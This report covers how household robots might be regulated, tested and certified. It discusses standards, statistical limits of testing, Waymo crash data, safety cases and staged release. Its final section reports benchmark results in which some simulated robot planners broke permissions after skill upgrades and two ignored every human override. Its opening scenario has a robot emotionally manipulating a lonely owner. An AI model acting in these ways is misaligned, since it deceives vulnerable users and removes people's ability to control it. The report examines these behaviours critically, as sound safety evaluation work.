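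Suppose the household humanoid tells its owner, an 80-year-old man who lives alone, that it will be lonely if he goes out. A designer following BS 8611 would record this as deception that could increase his dependence on the robot. The designer might delete the remark, then ask users whether they still believe the robot has feelings. The Chinese standard would forbid the maker from encouraging emotional dependence. It would also require the robot to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact and let him turn off its emotional mode with one touch.

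The British method lets designers consider context. For example, a robot seal comforts people with dementia partly because they become attached to it, and a designer could decide that the benefit outweighs the risk. But the guide is voluntary, so a company that earns money from long conversations can ignore it.

The Chinese draft would bind every maker, although parts of it will be hard to enforce. An inspector can press a button and see whether the emotional mode stops. Judging whether companionship is "excessive" is much harder, because two hours a day with a robot might be harmless for one person and replace all human contact for another. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) reports that the ministry also doesn't want makers to charge for basic companionship services. That would stop a company from making a lonely person pay to keep the robot talking, but it also implies that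 the robot ought to provide some companionship.

It would make sense to require the features an inspector can check, and to use a risk assessment like the one in BS 8611 for everything else. Someone outside the design team should review that assessment. China's rules for AI developers are a partial model. The draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* required companies and universities to set up ethics committees or hire outside ones, and China issued a final trial version in April 2026. But an in-house committee may hesitate to delay its employer's product.

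### ARC and approval for each site

The fourth proposal, *ARC*, starts from the idea that a robot's ability to do a job doesn't give it permission to do that job anywhere. Wybe Labs published it in September 2026 as a preprint without peer review. It has three layers:

1. The AI model takes Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic safety test.
2. An independent body examines the complete robot, including whether it recognises requests that it should refuse.
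3. The operator of each site, together with a named responsible person, authorises one robot to do one class of task there.

The third layer, the most unusual, authorises a robot to do a task in a particular setting. A robot could have permission to carry boxes in a warehouse but not in a care home, even though its abilities are the same in both. An authorisation starts as provisional and becomes "earned" after a period of supervised work. For a robot that works fairly independently near people in an institution, ARC suggests at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. The robot also has to follow its procedure for unexpected situations at least 98% of the time. This procedure includes securing whatever it is holding, moving to a safe position and calling a person.

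A minor injury or a near miss automatically suspends the robot's authorisation. If someone needs medical treatment or a vulnerable person suffers any harm, the robot loses its authorisation. None of the other proposals has such an immediate response to an accident. A national authority may need months to order a recall.

ARC has strict rules for households. Evidence from a factory or care home doesn't count towards approval in a household, because households are less controlled. If the humanoid helps someone out of a chair, a person has to supervise it live, however well it has performed. A robot that learns from the whole fleet's experience needs closer supervision unless someone approves its updates for each site. The company in the example could avoid the closer supervision by freezing the controller and testing every update before release.

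Cost is the obvious difficulty. ARC doesn't specify how many hours of supervision households need. If they need the same 400, supervision at $25 an hour would cost $10,000 for one class of task in one home, more than three times the price of the cheapest personal robots in China. For 10,000 robots, supervision would take 4 million hours, or a year's work for 2,000 people. If laundry, dishes and carrying count as separate classes, these figures could triple.

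Remote supervision would cut the cost to $1,000 per home if one person can watch ten robots by video, but a remote supervisor may react too late to stop a fall and would see much of the family's private life. Wybe Labs describes its thresholds as proposals that experiments have not confirmed. A regulator could lower them for a light, slow robot and raise them for one that carries boiling water.

Homes also lack an obvious person to enforce the rules. In a hospital, the site operator can be a manager who doesn't depend on the robot and answers to inspectors. In a household, the operator is presumably the owner, who has paid for the robot and wants to use it. If it bruises her toddler's arm, ARC would revoke its authorisation, so she has a strong reason not to report the bruise. The robot could report contacts automatically, but then the company would receive a record of accidents inside the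 home and would also have a reason to classify them as harmless. An outside body would need access to those records.

ARC is not fully independent either. Wybe Labs wrote two of the three schemes that it recommends combining, and an AI laboratory wrote the other. If makers also choose and pay the certifier, strict certifiers may lose customers to lenient ones. A public authority could reduce this problem by assigning certifiers to makers and publishing how many robots each certifier rejects.

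For hospitals and care homes, approving each site seems worth the effort, because one robot meets many vulnerable people and a manager is there to take responsibility. For private homes, it would be more practical to approve a robot model for a described type of home, such as a flat without stairs or small children, and have an installer check that each home fits the description. This would drop ARC's rule that every site needs its own evidence but keep the automatic suspension. The company in the example might then be able to sell its humanoid for flats in 2027, and would need further evidence before letting it carry laundry down a family's staircase.

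## How much testing would be enough

Suppose the company in the last example films its humanoid carrying laundry up a family's staircase 50 times without a fall. The film shows that the robot can climb stairs, but it is weak evidence of how often the robot falls. The company may have left out the climbs that went badly, and even if it didn't, 50 climbs are too few to rule out a fall every few weeks.

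### What demonstrations leave out

Makers often announce how many tasks their robots have completed. To judge safety from a claim of a million folded shirts, a buyer would also need to know how many hours the robots worked and how many times something went wrong, which together give a failure rate. She would need incidents rated on a severity scale, because a torn sleeve and a trapped finger may both count as failed folds, and a robot that bruises someone and then finishes the shirt has still completed its task. She would also need a record of the conditions, because folding a million shirts in an empty laboratory doesn't show that a robot is safe around toddlers.

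In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) similarly warns that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles the rare and messy situations that decide whether it is safe. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in collecting data on failures. Cass has an interest in making this claim because iMerit sells data services to AI developers.

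Sinha and colleagues want safety tests that grade failures by severity and continue after release. They also point out that testing safety in the real world is unsafe. For example, testers should not measure how often a robot scalds people by waiting for injuries to happen.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has dangerous failures at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without one is e^(−λn). After n clean hours, a tester can work out which failure rates would have made such a run unlikely. By the usual convention, "unlikely" means a chance below 5%:

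e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n hours without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. It also works for separate trials. After 50 climbs without a fall, the humanoid might still fall on up to 6% of future climbs, so a family that does three loads of laundry a week could see a fall every five or six weeks.

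Under this rule, completing ARC's suggested 400 supervised hours without an intervention shows only that a robot's rate is below about one intervention per 133 hours. Showing that it meets ARC's limit of one per 400 hours takes 1,200 hours without an intervention.

Suppose a regulator wants fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the limit for performance level d. The maker would need 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. The table shows how long different fleets would take to log those hours, and how many dangerous failures they would have each year if the true rate were one per million hours.

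| Robots | Hours per day each | Days to reach 3 million hours | Dangerous failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1,500 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 15 | 73 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 4 | 292 |

A test fleet of 100 robots would need more than four years to complete the testing, and a fleet of 10,000 would need 15 days. But a maker with that many robots has already deployed them, so its customers and their families would be the test subjects.

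At one dangerous failure per million hours, 100,000 robots working 8 hours a day would have about 0.8 dangerous failures a day. If one in 20 of those failures hurt somebody, about 15 people would be injured each year. A regulator could instead limit the whole fleet to one dangerous failure a year. A fleet of any size would then have to run for three years without a dangerous failure to show that it meets the limit.

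A robot must fail much less often than the target rate to have a good chance of passing. One that fails at exactly the target rate of once per million hours has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. A robot that fails half as often has a 22% chance, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the maker needs about 4.7 million hours in total, provided it leaves the robot unchanged.

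The formula is also valid only if test hours resemble real use and somebody notices every dangerous failure. If children were nearby for only 1% of the 3 million hours, the maker has 30,000 hours of evidence about children, and the upper bound around them is one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. If people notice only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles.

### The classic limits

Testing quickly becomes impractical as the reliability target gets stricter. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114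 years.

Testing would still take too long even if bugs were fixed along the way. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended this trend to the required reliability and estimated that finding the last bug that needed fixing would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up early, so testers remove them first, leaving many faults that each cause failures very rarely. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures grew less than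 fourfold. They also cite large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The fleet would need to drive billions of miles to show that it was 20% safer than human drivers.

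Sufficient testing is more achievable for robots than for aircraft computers, because one dangerous failure per million hours is a far looser target than one per 10 billion, and makers can build robots by the thousand. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

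### Testing the monitor instead of the robot

A safety function that acts only occasionally takes much less effort to test. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring such a function by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it is needed. Their example is the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

Suppose a robot arm's learned controller commands a dangerous movement once every 1,000 hours, and a separate monitor has to block it. To keep dangerous failures below one per million hours, the monitor must fail less than once in every 1,000 dangerous commands. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would show this with 95% confidence. At one test a minute, they would take 50 hours, whereas testing the whole system directly would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

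This is perhaps the best statistical argument for a separate monitor. But the tests have to resemble the conditions in which the robot will need the monitor, including glare or a dirty lens. The maker also has to check that dangerous commands occur no more than once every 1,000 hours. The result covers only hazards that the monitor can detect.

### What driverless taxis have shown

Driverless taxis probably have the best-measured safety record of any autonomous machine that works among the public. Waymo's latest figures, published on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives crashes per million miles.

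| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

To compare its cars fairly with human drivers, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and counts them regardless of who was at fault. The human rates come from police records and mileage data for the same areas, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city.

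In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had no crashes with a serious injury in 67.1 million miles. By the rule of three, the upper bound on their rate of such crashes is 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the local human rate of 0.15. They had none in Atlanta either, but they drove only 8.6 million miles there. The upper bound for Atlanta is 0.35, above the local human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

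An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion with less data. It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

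### How far to trust the taxi record

The adjustment for unreported crashes uses a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Even without the adjustment, the injury rate for human drivers would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The limited conditions are a more serious problem. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) say that current data reflect restricted operation, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo acknowledges that the comparison leaves out motorways, that none of the five cities has much snow, and that the human rates don't account for the time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive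 person.

Deaths are still too rare to support a conclusion. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely reach 95% confidence. But the Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

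The newspaper's figures show why crash counts should be compared with miles driven. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but it also put more cars on the road, so the counts alone can't show whether the cars became more dangerous. Of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

Household robots will be harder to assess than self-driving cars. They do many different tasks, and there is no equivalent of decades of police crash records to show how often people hurt each other while folding laundry or carrying pans. The case for releasing them early is also weaker. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for better ones. That benefit depends on human driving being dangerous. Folding laundry rarely injures anyone,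 so a robot that does it slightly more safely than a person would prevent almost no injuries.

### Simulation corrected by real trials

A maker can simulate a robot dropping 10,000 pans overnight without the risk of burning anyone. But simulators often model friction, soft objects and people inaccurately, so the maker needs some way to correct the simulated results.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running some trials twice, once in simulation and once on the real robot under matching conditions. The average difference between the two measures the simulator's bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

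real failure rate ≈ simulated rate over all runs + average (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose a robot fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 200 paired trials, the real robot fails 14 times and the simulated one 9 times, with 7 failures in common. The simulator undercounted failures by 5 in 200, or 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 6.5%. Because the real and simulated results usually agree, this estimate is about as precise as one from 290 real trials without a simulator. If they rarely agreed, the simulation would add almost no precision.

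In tests with two kinds of learned controller, the method saved more than 20–25% of the effort on real hardware. That would help a research team with one robot arm, but for a target of one dangerous failure per million hours, a similar saving would still leave more than 2 million hours of real-world testing. The method also assumes that the paired trials are a fair sample of the conditions the robot will meet. If no dangerous failure happens in those trials, researchers can't use them to check whether the simulator represents dangerous failures correctly.

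### Learned simulators and faster comparisons

Engineers have to build a conventional simulator object by object, whereas a learned world simulator is trained on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras would see after each command. Google DeepMind has evaluated its Gemini robot controllers in a learned simulator based on its video model Veo. A tester could use such a simulator to describe a child running into the kitchen and watch what the controller does, without endangering a real child.

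These models often predict poorly in situations missing from their training data, as Sinha and colleagues note. Recordings of robots contain few serious accidents, because people try to prevent them. A simulator trained on those recordings might show a pan of burning oil going out by itself, and the controller would pass a test it should have failed. Developers therefore need to check the simulator against real outcomes for the kind of failure being tested, but they will have few such outcomes for the worst failures.

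Often a maker only wants to know whether a new controller is better than the old one. Fixing the number of trials beforehand wastes trials if the difference is obvious after 20. Checking after every trial and stopping at the first apparent difference is worse, because each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better Than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) gives a near-optimal rule for when to stop. Rules of this kind let the tester check the results repeatedly while keeping the overall risk of a false conclusion below a chosen limit. They assume that both controllers face the same mix of conditions.

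Such a comparison can't show that the better controller is safe, and it saves little testing time when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a controller that fails once per million hours from one that fails twice, a maker using a conventional statistical test would need to run each for roughly 19 million hours.

### Why an update can void old evidence

Each hour of testing without a failure is evidence about the version of the software that was running. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be than the old one. They see no way to become confident in a fix except by running the fixed software for a long time without a failure.

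A maker with 100 robots working 20 hours a day collects 60,000 hours in a month. If it updates the robots monthly and restarts the count each time, it can never show that the current version has fewer than one dangerous failure in 20,000 hours. A maker with 10,000 robots could show a failure rate as low as one in 2 million hours, but only after its customers had used the new version for a month.

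Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each. Combining data this way is common in road safety research, and recent miles make up most of the total. The combined record is good evidence that the company's releases have been safe so far, but weaker evidence about the next release, which could contain a new fault.

The monitor's 3,000 clean tests still apply after an update if the monitor runs on its own computer and the maker hasn't changed it. But the update may change how often the robot needs the monitor. If a new controller commands a dangerous movement every 100 hours instead of every 1,000, the robot will have ten times as many dangerous failures with the same monitor.

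### The state of robot injury data

No public body appears to publish how many injuries robots cause per hour of operation. The available records mostly describe single cases. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with commercial robots, includes one from March 2018, based on an American workplace safety record. A 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the machines so that he could watch them. During the third cycle he stepped into one robot's area, and its arm struck his head and killed him (The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*).

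Studying a death involving a robot arm might lead a designer to add a sensor that stops the arm when someone enters its work area. But a single case can't show whether such deaths are becoming more or less common, because nobody has recorded how many hours similar robots ran without a death.

Most known incidents involving humanoid robots were filmed. Newspapers on several continents report a kick at an amusement park, but probably nobody outside the family hears about a finger pinched in a kitchen. The public record may therefore exaggerate some dangers and omit others.

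American rules on self-driving cars show what to avoid. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, which IIHS notes only Waymo volunteers. *Rise of the machines*, a study that used these reports, found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving Zoox's, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company without mileage. The researchers also had to discard hundreds of duplicate reports and judge the severity of the remaining crashes from written descriptions. The paper calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

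A reporting rule for robots could avoid these problems if regulators wrote it before the fleets grew much larger. Each maker would report its robots' working hours by software version and type of place, and every injury on a common severity scale. Robots can log their own hours, so the cost should be small. Near misses would be worth including too, because they are more frequent than injuries and could reveal a bad update sooner. As with ARC, someone other than the maker would have to audit the logs.

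## Safety cases and staged release

A robot maker might have honest, audited incident logs, test hours without incidents, a proof about its safety monitor and a certificate for its stop button. None of these shows on its own that the robot is safe in somebody's kitchen, so engineers combine them in a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

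### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this robot is safe enough when it carries hot drinks to adults in a flat without stairs". The claim includes the operating conditions because nobody could defend it for every home. Its author then splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. One might be that the robot keeps a cup upright when someone bumps into it, supported by 300 push tests.

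*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to diagram a safety argument. Each claim is a "goal" that branches into smaller goals and finally into evidence, with boxes at the side for context and assumptions. The diagram makes it easy to spot a goal with no evidence beneath it.

Even good evidence can give a claim weak support. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) therefore also records warrants and defeaters in its example safety case for a fictional robot company's AI coding agent. A warrant states what a step in the argument depends on, for example that the pushes in the push tests are as hard as a running child's. A defeater is anything that could undo a claim, such as a thick rug that makes the robot tip when pushed. Whoever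 writes the safety case must answer each defeater or admit that it is still open.

### SACE, AMLAS and UL 4600

SACE, which the University of York first issued in 2022, is a method for building a safety case for a whole autonomous system. The top claim is that the machine is safe within its stated operating conditions and remains safe if it leaves them. The maker supports both parts of this claim through eight stages of work, from defining the operating conditions and finding hazardous scenarios to checking the design and testing the finished machine.

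The description of operating conditions needs enough detail to identify risks, but too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Hawkins and colleagues point out that "doors" is too vague for an office robot, because a laser scanner may not detect a glass one. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, "people" is too vague, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety.

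To find hazardous scenarios, the maker takes each decision the robot has to make and compares what is actually there with what the robot detects. A robot with an object in its path can carry on, slow down, go around the object or stop. If it hasn't detected the object, it will probably carry on and hit it. If it has, it could still choose badly, and even stopping may block a corridor that people need. A test of the robot's vision alone would miss these bad choices.

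AMLAS is York's companion method for a single learned component, such as software that recognises people. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: the component's role in safety, its requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The developer has to translate a requirement about the world into one about the software's output. In the paper's driving example, the car must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away. For the software, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

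AMLAS suits some parts of a robot better than others. The 2021 guidance focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before release, and Paterson and colleagues say their main concern is conventional machine learning, not generative models. A maker could apply AMLAS fairly directly to a model that detects children, but would have to adapt it for a vision-language-action model that controls the whole task or a balance controller trained by trial and error.

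UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020, for autonomous products that work without human supervision. Most of its guidance concerns road vehicles. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* says the safety case must continue throughout the product's life. The maker must also keep a hazard log, according to the 2020 edition sold by ANSI. The standard lists many topics for the maker to consider, but its scope statement, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600*, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". UL says the standard sets no pass mark for safety and no acceptable level of risk. A maker can therefore produce a complete safety case for a target that is too lax.

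### What aviation adds

Nobody can check a neural network line by line, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for learning assurance, which is evidence about how the developer produced the model. The developer has to show that the data represent the operating conditions, that it controlled the training process, and that the model works on data it hasn't seen. The developer must then check the model again on the aircraft's computer. This matters for robots too, because makers often compress a model to fit on board, and the compressed version may miss a child that the original detected.

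EASA's first usable guidance covered only software that assists a human, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). A 2024 update added software that works in a team with a human, which is still less autonomous than a drone that makes its own decisions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that EASA's guidance at the time didn't mention assurance cases, while a NASA report described them as the most suitable way to set out the safety argument for increasingly autonomous aircraft. A maker can use EASA's learning assurance as the evidence for one branch of a safety case.

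### A robot that carries tea

Suppose a wheeled household robot carries tea from the kitchen to an adult in the living room. Water at 60 °C can seriously burn an adult's skin in about five seconds, and a child's skin sooner. The robot could tip the cup over someone, hand it to a person who can't hold it, or leave it where a child can reach it. One hazardous scenario in SACE's format would be that the robot is carrying tea, a toddler is in its path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The table shows part of an invented safety case.

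| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tea is below 60 °C when the robot sets off | 200 comparisons of the tray's thermometer with an accurate one | A thick mug whose base is cooler than the tea |
| A tipped cup releases less than a teaspoon | Drop tests on 500 lidded cups | An owner who uses an ordinary mug |
| The robot keeps the cup upright when bumped | Push tests on hard floors and carpet | A child who hangs on the tray |
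| The robot keeps the tea out of children's reach | Tests of the child detector in 50 furnished rooms | A toddler under a blanket |
| If the operating conditions no longer hold, the robot puts the tea somewhere safe | Tests with visitors and sensor faults | A change that the robot doesn't notice |

The child detector is the weakest part of the safety case, because the last two claims both depend on it. If it misses a visiting toddler, the robot keeps going and also fails to detect that anything has changed. Suppose a child is nearby in one delivery out of 20, and the detector misses one child in 100. The robot carries tea near an undetected child once every 2,000 deliveries. At four deliveries a day, this happens about once every 500 days in any one home, but 20 times a day across a fleet of 10,000 robots.

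A tray that stops the robot from moving unless the cup has a locked lid would be a better remedy than more testing, which would measure the miss rate more precisely without lowering it. If the lid fails once in 1,000 deliveries, independently of the detector, a faulty lid and an unnoticed child coincide once every 2 million deliveries, or about every 50 days across the fleet. Few of those cases would end in a burn. Under AMLAS, a conventional backup can reduce what the developer has to prove about the learned component.

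The lid no longer protects anyone once the owner takes it off and puts the cup on a low table. The safety case therefore has to state where the robot's job ends and the assumptions made about the owner. It can also include what SACE calls a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions in which a machine with a fault can still operate. For example, a robot with a broken thermometer could continue to carry cold drinks.

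### The Nimrod criticism

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that competent work on the safety case could have prevented the disaster.

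Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. They missed the serious danger of fuel igniting near a hot air duct. BAE Systems presented its work as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still marked as open. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without properly checking BAE Systems' reports.

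A robot maker could make the same mistake without lying. If the company has announced a launch date, engineers testing the child detector may choose bright, tidy rooms because those are available. Every result in the safety case would be true, but nobody would have checked whether the robot detects a child-sized dummy under a blanket. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this tendency, confirmation bias, among the published criticisms of safety cases. Other critics say that developers get little guidance on building a good argument and that safety cases express uncertainty poorly.

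### Assessors, counter-evidence and publication

The usual defence against this bias is an independent assessor. UL 4600 requires both a self-assessment and an independent one, but Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the independent assessor may be an employee of the maker. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, says that this assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess the engineering.

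The Nimrod's safety adviser was a separate company and still failed, so hiring outsiders isn't enough. An assessor also needs the raw test results, enough time to read them and the authority to refuse approval.

Recording defeaters addresses the bias more directly, because it gives people a reason to look for problems. The fictional company's managers have to decide whether to fund more work on its coding agent, so the agent's safety case makes an unusually modest claim. It argues only that they could make a case for deployment once certain controls exist and the evidence meets its targets. A robot maker could go further and pay a separate team for each serious defeater it finds. The log should include the doubts the maker rejected, with its reasons, so that an assessor can disagree. It will still miss any doubts that nobody thought of.

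Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who run the equipment do more of the work. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because asking a team to show risk rather than safety changes the question it starts with.

If makers publish their safety cases, outsiders can look for errors too. Uber's self-driving division released its safety case framework in July 2019. A framework shows which claims a company intends to support, but outsiders also need the test results to check those claims. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) publishes a safety case for the machine-learning component of an emergency braking system for pedestrians. The case follows AMLAS, a process that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence for one component.

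Researchers have also built an explicit safety case for a drone that inspects underground mines (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*). GPS doesn't work there, so the drone has to retrace its path and land safely if it loses its signal. The hazards range from clipping a wall to causing an explosion.

These examples come from a car developer and researchers, none of whom sell household robots. A household robot company worried about revealing trade secrets could publish its claims, open doubts and test results without its source code.

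### Releasing robots in stages

SACE covers only work done before deployment, which cannot settle every doubt. In a staged release, the maker starts with a few robots under tight limits and relaxes the limits as evidence accumulates. Here is a hypothetical plan for the tea robot.

| Stage | Robots | What they carry, and where | Deliveries before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Lukewarm water in employees' homes | 2,000 |
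| 2 | 200 | Tea in lidded cups, in homes without children | 20,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | The same, in homes that children visit | 200,000 |

Lukewarm water lets the company count spills without scalding anyone. Limiting the number of robots and homes also limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. Children appear only in the last stage, so the company should test the child detector separately before it starts stage 3.

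Each stage also needs a rule for stopping. Suppose the company decides that one spill in 10,000 deliveries is acceptable. A robot that spills at exactly that rate would average two spills in Stage 2 and have less than a 2% chance of six or more, so a rule to stop at the sixth spill would rarely stop a robot that meets the target. If the true rate is four times the target, the rule would stop the release about 81% of the time. A burn that needs medical treatment should stop the release immediately.

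The company has to set these numbers before the stage begins, because after a sixth spill it could easily find a reason not to count one of them, such as an unusual rug or a cup the owner had overfilled. An outside body should hold the rule and receive the incident reports, including near misses such as a cup that tipped but didn't leak.

The third edition of UL 4600, dated 17 March 2023, defines one kind of safety performance indicator more precisely and adds requirements on how a vehicle behaves after an incident. A safety performance indicator measures whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the tea robot, the company could have people review a sample of recordings, with the owners' consent, and count the children the detector missed. If it missed three in 100 instead of the claimed one, the claim would be false even if nobody had been hurt.

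*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly calls for a "living deployment argument" that makers update as they learn from incidents and test again when the robot's body changes. If the tea robot got a new gripper, its makers would have to test again whether it keeps the cup upright, even with the same software. *ACCESS* (2024) argues for doing some of the checks while the machine is running. For instance, the tea robot could check its lid and thermometer before every trip.

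A safety case also helps show when an update needs fresh approval, because the maker can trace which claims depend on the part that changed. A new voice affects almost none of the claims about tea. A new vision model means rechecking every claim that relies on the child detector, and retraining a single controller that does everything means rechecking most of the case.

The maker should release major updates in stages too. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes a spill every 500 deliveries, and the company needs three days to notice and reverse it. The fault will cause about 2 spills in that time if 100 robots have the update, and about 240 if all 10,000 have it.

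### What EmbodiedGovBench tested

A robot also has to notice when an update has changed what it may do. *EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark published by Qin, Luan and colleagues in April 2026, tested this with four planning systems in simulated homes. It used 125 scenarios, 25 each on forbidden actions, degraded sensors, recovery from faults, upgrades and human override. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no action satisfied every rule.

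In the upgrade scenarios, one of the robot's skills changed during a task. The skill might get a new version number, lose a permission or become obsolete. The robot had to detect the change, check its plan against the new permissions, and then continue or refuse.

| System | Upgrades noticed | Permission violation rate | Adaptation score (0 to 1) | Upgrade tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action most likely to be feasible | 68% | 28% | 0 | 100% |
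| Aims only to complete the task | 40% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Writes its own code to combine skills | 40% | 47% | 0 | 100% |
| Has added rule checks | 100% | 0% | 0.32 | 80% |

A buyer who looked only at completed tasks would choose any of the first three systems over the one that obeyed the new permissions. Even that system rarely found a good way to continue after an upgrade. The gap in completed tasks was wider across the whole benchmark, where the obedient system completed 70% and the others completed 88–90%. It also obeyed every human override, while two of the others ignored them all.

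The recovery scenarios revealed much less. Qin and colleagues made the robot miss its grip, blocked its path or made a skill time out, and added another fault in about 30% of cases. All four systems got full marks for dealing with the problem locally, although they completed only 44–48% of the tasks. Retrying rarely broke a rule, and the researchers acknowledge that the scenarios were not hard enough to distinguish good recovery from bad.

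The results are weak evidence about how real robots would behave. Two of the systems are simplified imitations of well-known planners. The same team wrote the rules, the correct answers and the system with rule checks, so that system's high score mostly shows that the benchmark can detect such checks. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, it gives the code-writing system's rate of noticing degraded sensors as both 40% and 88%.

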